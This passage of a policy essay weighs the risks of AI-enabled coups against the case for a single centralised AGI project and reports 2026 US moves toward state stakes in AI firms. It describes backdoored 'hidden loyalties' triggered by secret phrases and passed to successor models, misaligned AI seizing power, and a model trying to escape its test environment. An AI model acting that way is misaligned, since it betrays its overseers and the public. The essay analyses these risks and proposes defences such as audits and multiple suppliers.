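If AI systems fly the drones, run the police databases and do most of the office work, far fewer people can refuse orders. A head of government could order officials to make these systems loyal to that leader personally instead of to the law. Since the systems could replace people gradually and openly, with each replacement presented as a way to save money, there might be no obvious moment to resist.

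Insiders at an AI project might also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in every test but to serve them when an opportunity arose. If the loyalty were triggered only by a phrase the insiders knew, testers who sent the model random questions would almost certainly miss it. A model that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on, and armed forces might buy the later versions without knowing about it.

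Exclusive access would make both dangers worse. The leaders of a project could run many copies of a model that nobody else had, and use them to plan a takeover, break into computer systems, design weapons or win over the people they still needed. Their opponents would have no comparable help and might not know that the model existed.

A single AGI project would create this kind of access deliberately. MAGIC would divide formal ownership among many countries, but Hausenloy and colleagues want only a small, carefully selected group to do the most advanced research. They would also make it a crime for staff to reveal secrets. Unless the treaty protected whistleblowers, a researcher who discovered a hidden loyalty could go to prison for warning the public.

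Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the single site in a neutral country such as Singapore. If that country's government or a more powerful neighbour seized the site, no other country would have an equivalent one. The 1946 plan would have spread out the Atomic Development Authority's plants to prevent this.

### Remedies, and what supporters of centralisation reply

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and enforce rules against misuse by their own senior staff. They also recommend that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that developers share their best systems with several parties, so that legislators, courts and others who are supposed to restrain a government do not have to rely on weaker AI than the government uses.

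They want governments to set legal limits on their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supply a third of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one company's model affects only that third. The protection is much weaker if all three companies build on the same model.

A single project could adopt most of these measures, but it could not offer several independent suppliers. It could divide its staff into competing teams, though one chain of command would still control them all.

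Aschenbrenner replies that private ownership is worse. A chief executive with exclusive access to a superintelligent system would answer to a board, which might be weak, while a government project would answer to courts, legislators and voters. The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a similar point about billionaires in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Both are right that a few people could still have exclusive access if AI is left with companies. But a government, unlike a company, already has an army and a police force. If it also had the only advanced AI, courts and legislators might find it much harder to restrain.

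Supporters of centralisation can also reply that a misaligned AI would be more dangerous than a human dictator, so preventing a race should come first. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argued that people who use AI to seize power make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because they have to trust the AI with a great deal and cannot easily let others supervise it while the plot is secret. If so, protection against coups also reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

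The choice between one project and several depends partly on how quickly a failure would unfold. If one uncontrolled system could defeat everyone before anyone responded, each additional project would add to the danger, as in the 9.6% example. If a failure or a coup took months, other laboratories with similar systems could help to stop it. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. A single project is also harder to undo if it turns out to be the wrong choice, because merging several projects later is much easier than taking exclusive control away from people who already have it.

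AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy recommendation, describes a way to slow the race without creating a monopoly. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Far more people would then know enough to notice a dangerous plan, but more people would also be able to build a dangerous system, so the delay would depend on very good enforcement. Publishing research is also nearly the opposite of what MAGIC proposes.

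### Owning a model does not contain it

Transferring a model to a government doesn't change its weights, so it will behave as it did before. If it tried to get out of its test environment, it will still try. A public owner would need the same tools as a private one: tested isolation, limits on outgoing data, restrictions on what the model may do, and people who can shut it down and are watching closely enough to know when. MAGIC's design has some of these, such as an isolated network and a ban on strengthening models that haven't been proved safe.

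A new owner can change which of these measures the project pays for and who may overrule the safety staff. A public owner might be able to accept a delay long enough to bankrupt a company. But governments face pressure too, especially when competing with a foreign rival, and a project under military command might connect a model to weapons that no company would let it use.

Public ownership can remove a check on government power. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, the government had to persuade, punish or replace an outside supplier. If the government had owned Claude, it might only have had to give an order.

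### Stakes without a takeover in 2026

The American government moved towards owning parts of the technology industry in 2026, but it did not bring AGI development into a single project. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic stayed out of the plan. A few weeks later, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026).

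A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $43 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. The shares would have gone into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. Such a stake would give the public a share of OpenAI's profits but little control, because OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors. Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares in a public benefit fund inside the company also shares money rather than control. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that Anthropic had not explained who would decide how to spend the money.

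Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on their boards, and would use them to block decisions that could harm citizens. At a company like Anthropic, the government would need the board seats, because the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters and half of the Class A stock would therefore carry only about a quarter.

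Free-market critics object that the government would be both regulator and participant. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees such proposals as the latest in a long series of calls for political control of new information technology. The conflict of interest is a real problem. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models while OpenAI was preparing to release one. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI, it would have stood to profit from that order.

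Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a separate public fund with limited voting rights could reduce this conflict. That would keep politicians further from a company's decisions but make the stake less useful for stopping a dangerous model. Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun through shares, subsidies and government contracts, and not only in the United States. India, for example, may take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support.

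By late October the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares or rights to acquire them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The examples in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* include chipmakers, mining companies and U.S. Steel, but no developer of leading AI models. The largest is a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI company could do more to stop a model release than a much larger holding of ordinary stock, though an administration could also use it to punish a company it disliked.

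Two other government efforts have drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department began in November 2025, applies AI to scientific research. Developers have promised it $2.4 billion of computing power, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), but they still own their models. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares this with Roosevelt's decision to give the bomb to the military, because Trump's move concentrates decisions in the executive branch and leaves Congress out. But Clayton's task is to coordinate policy, whereas Roosevelt's officials ran the laboratories.

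RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop next. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the strategy includes building tools to verify possible agreements and preparing emergency plans. Verification tools would be useful under almost any of these proposals. Without them, a country that agreed to stop training powerful models would have to trust its rivals to do the same, which neither side was willing to do in 1946.
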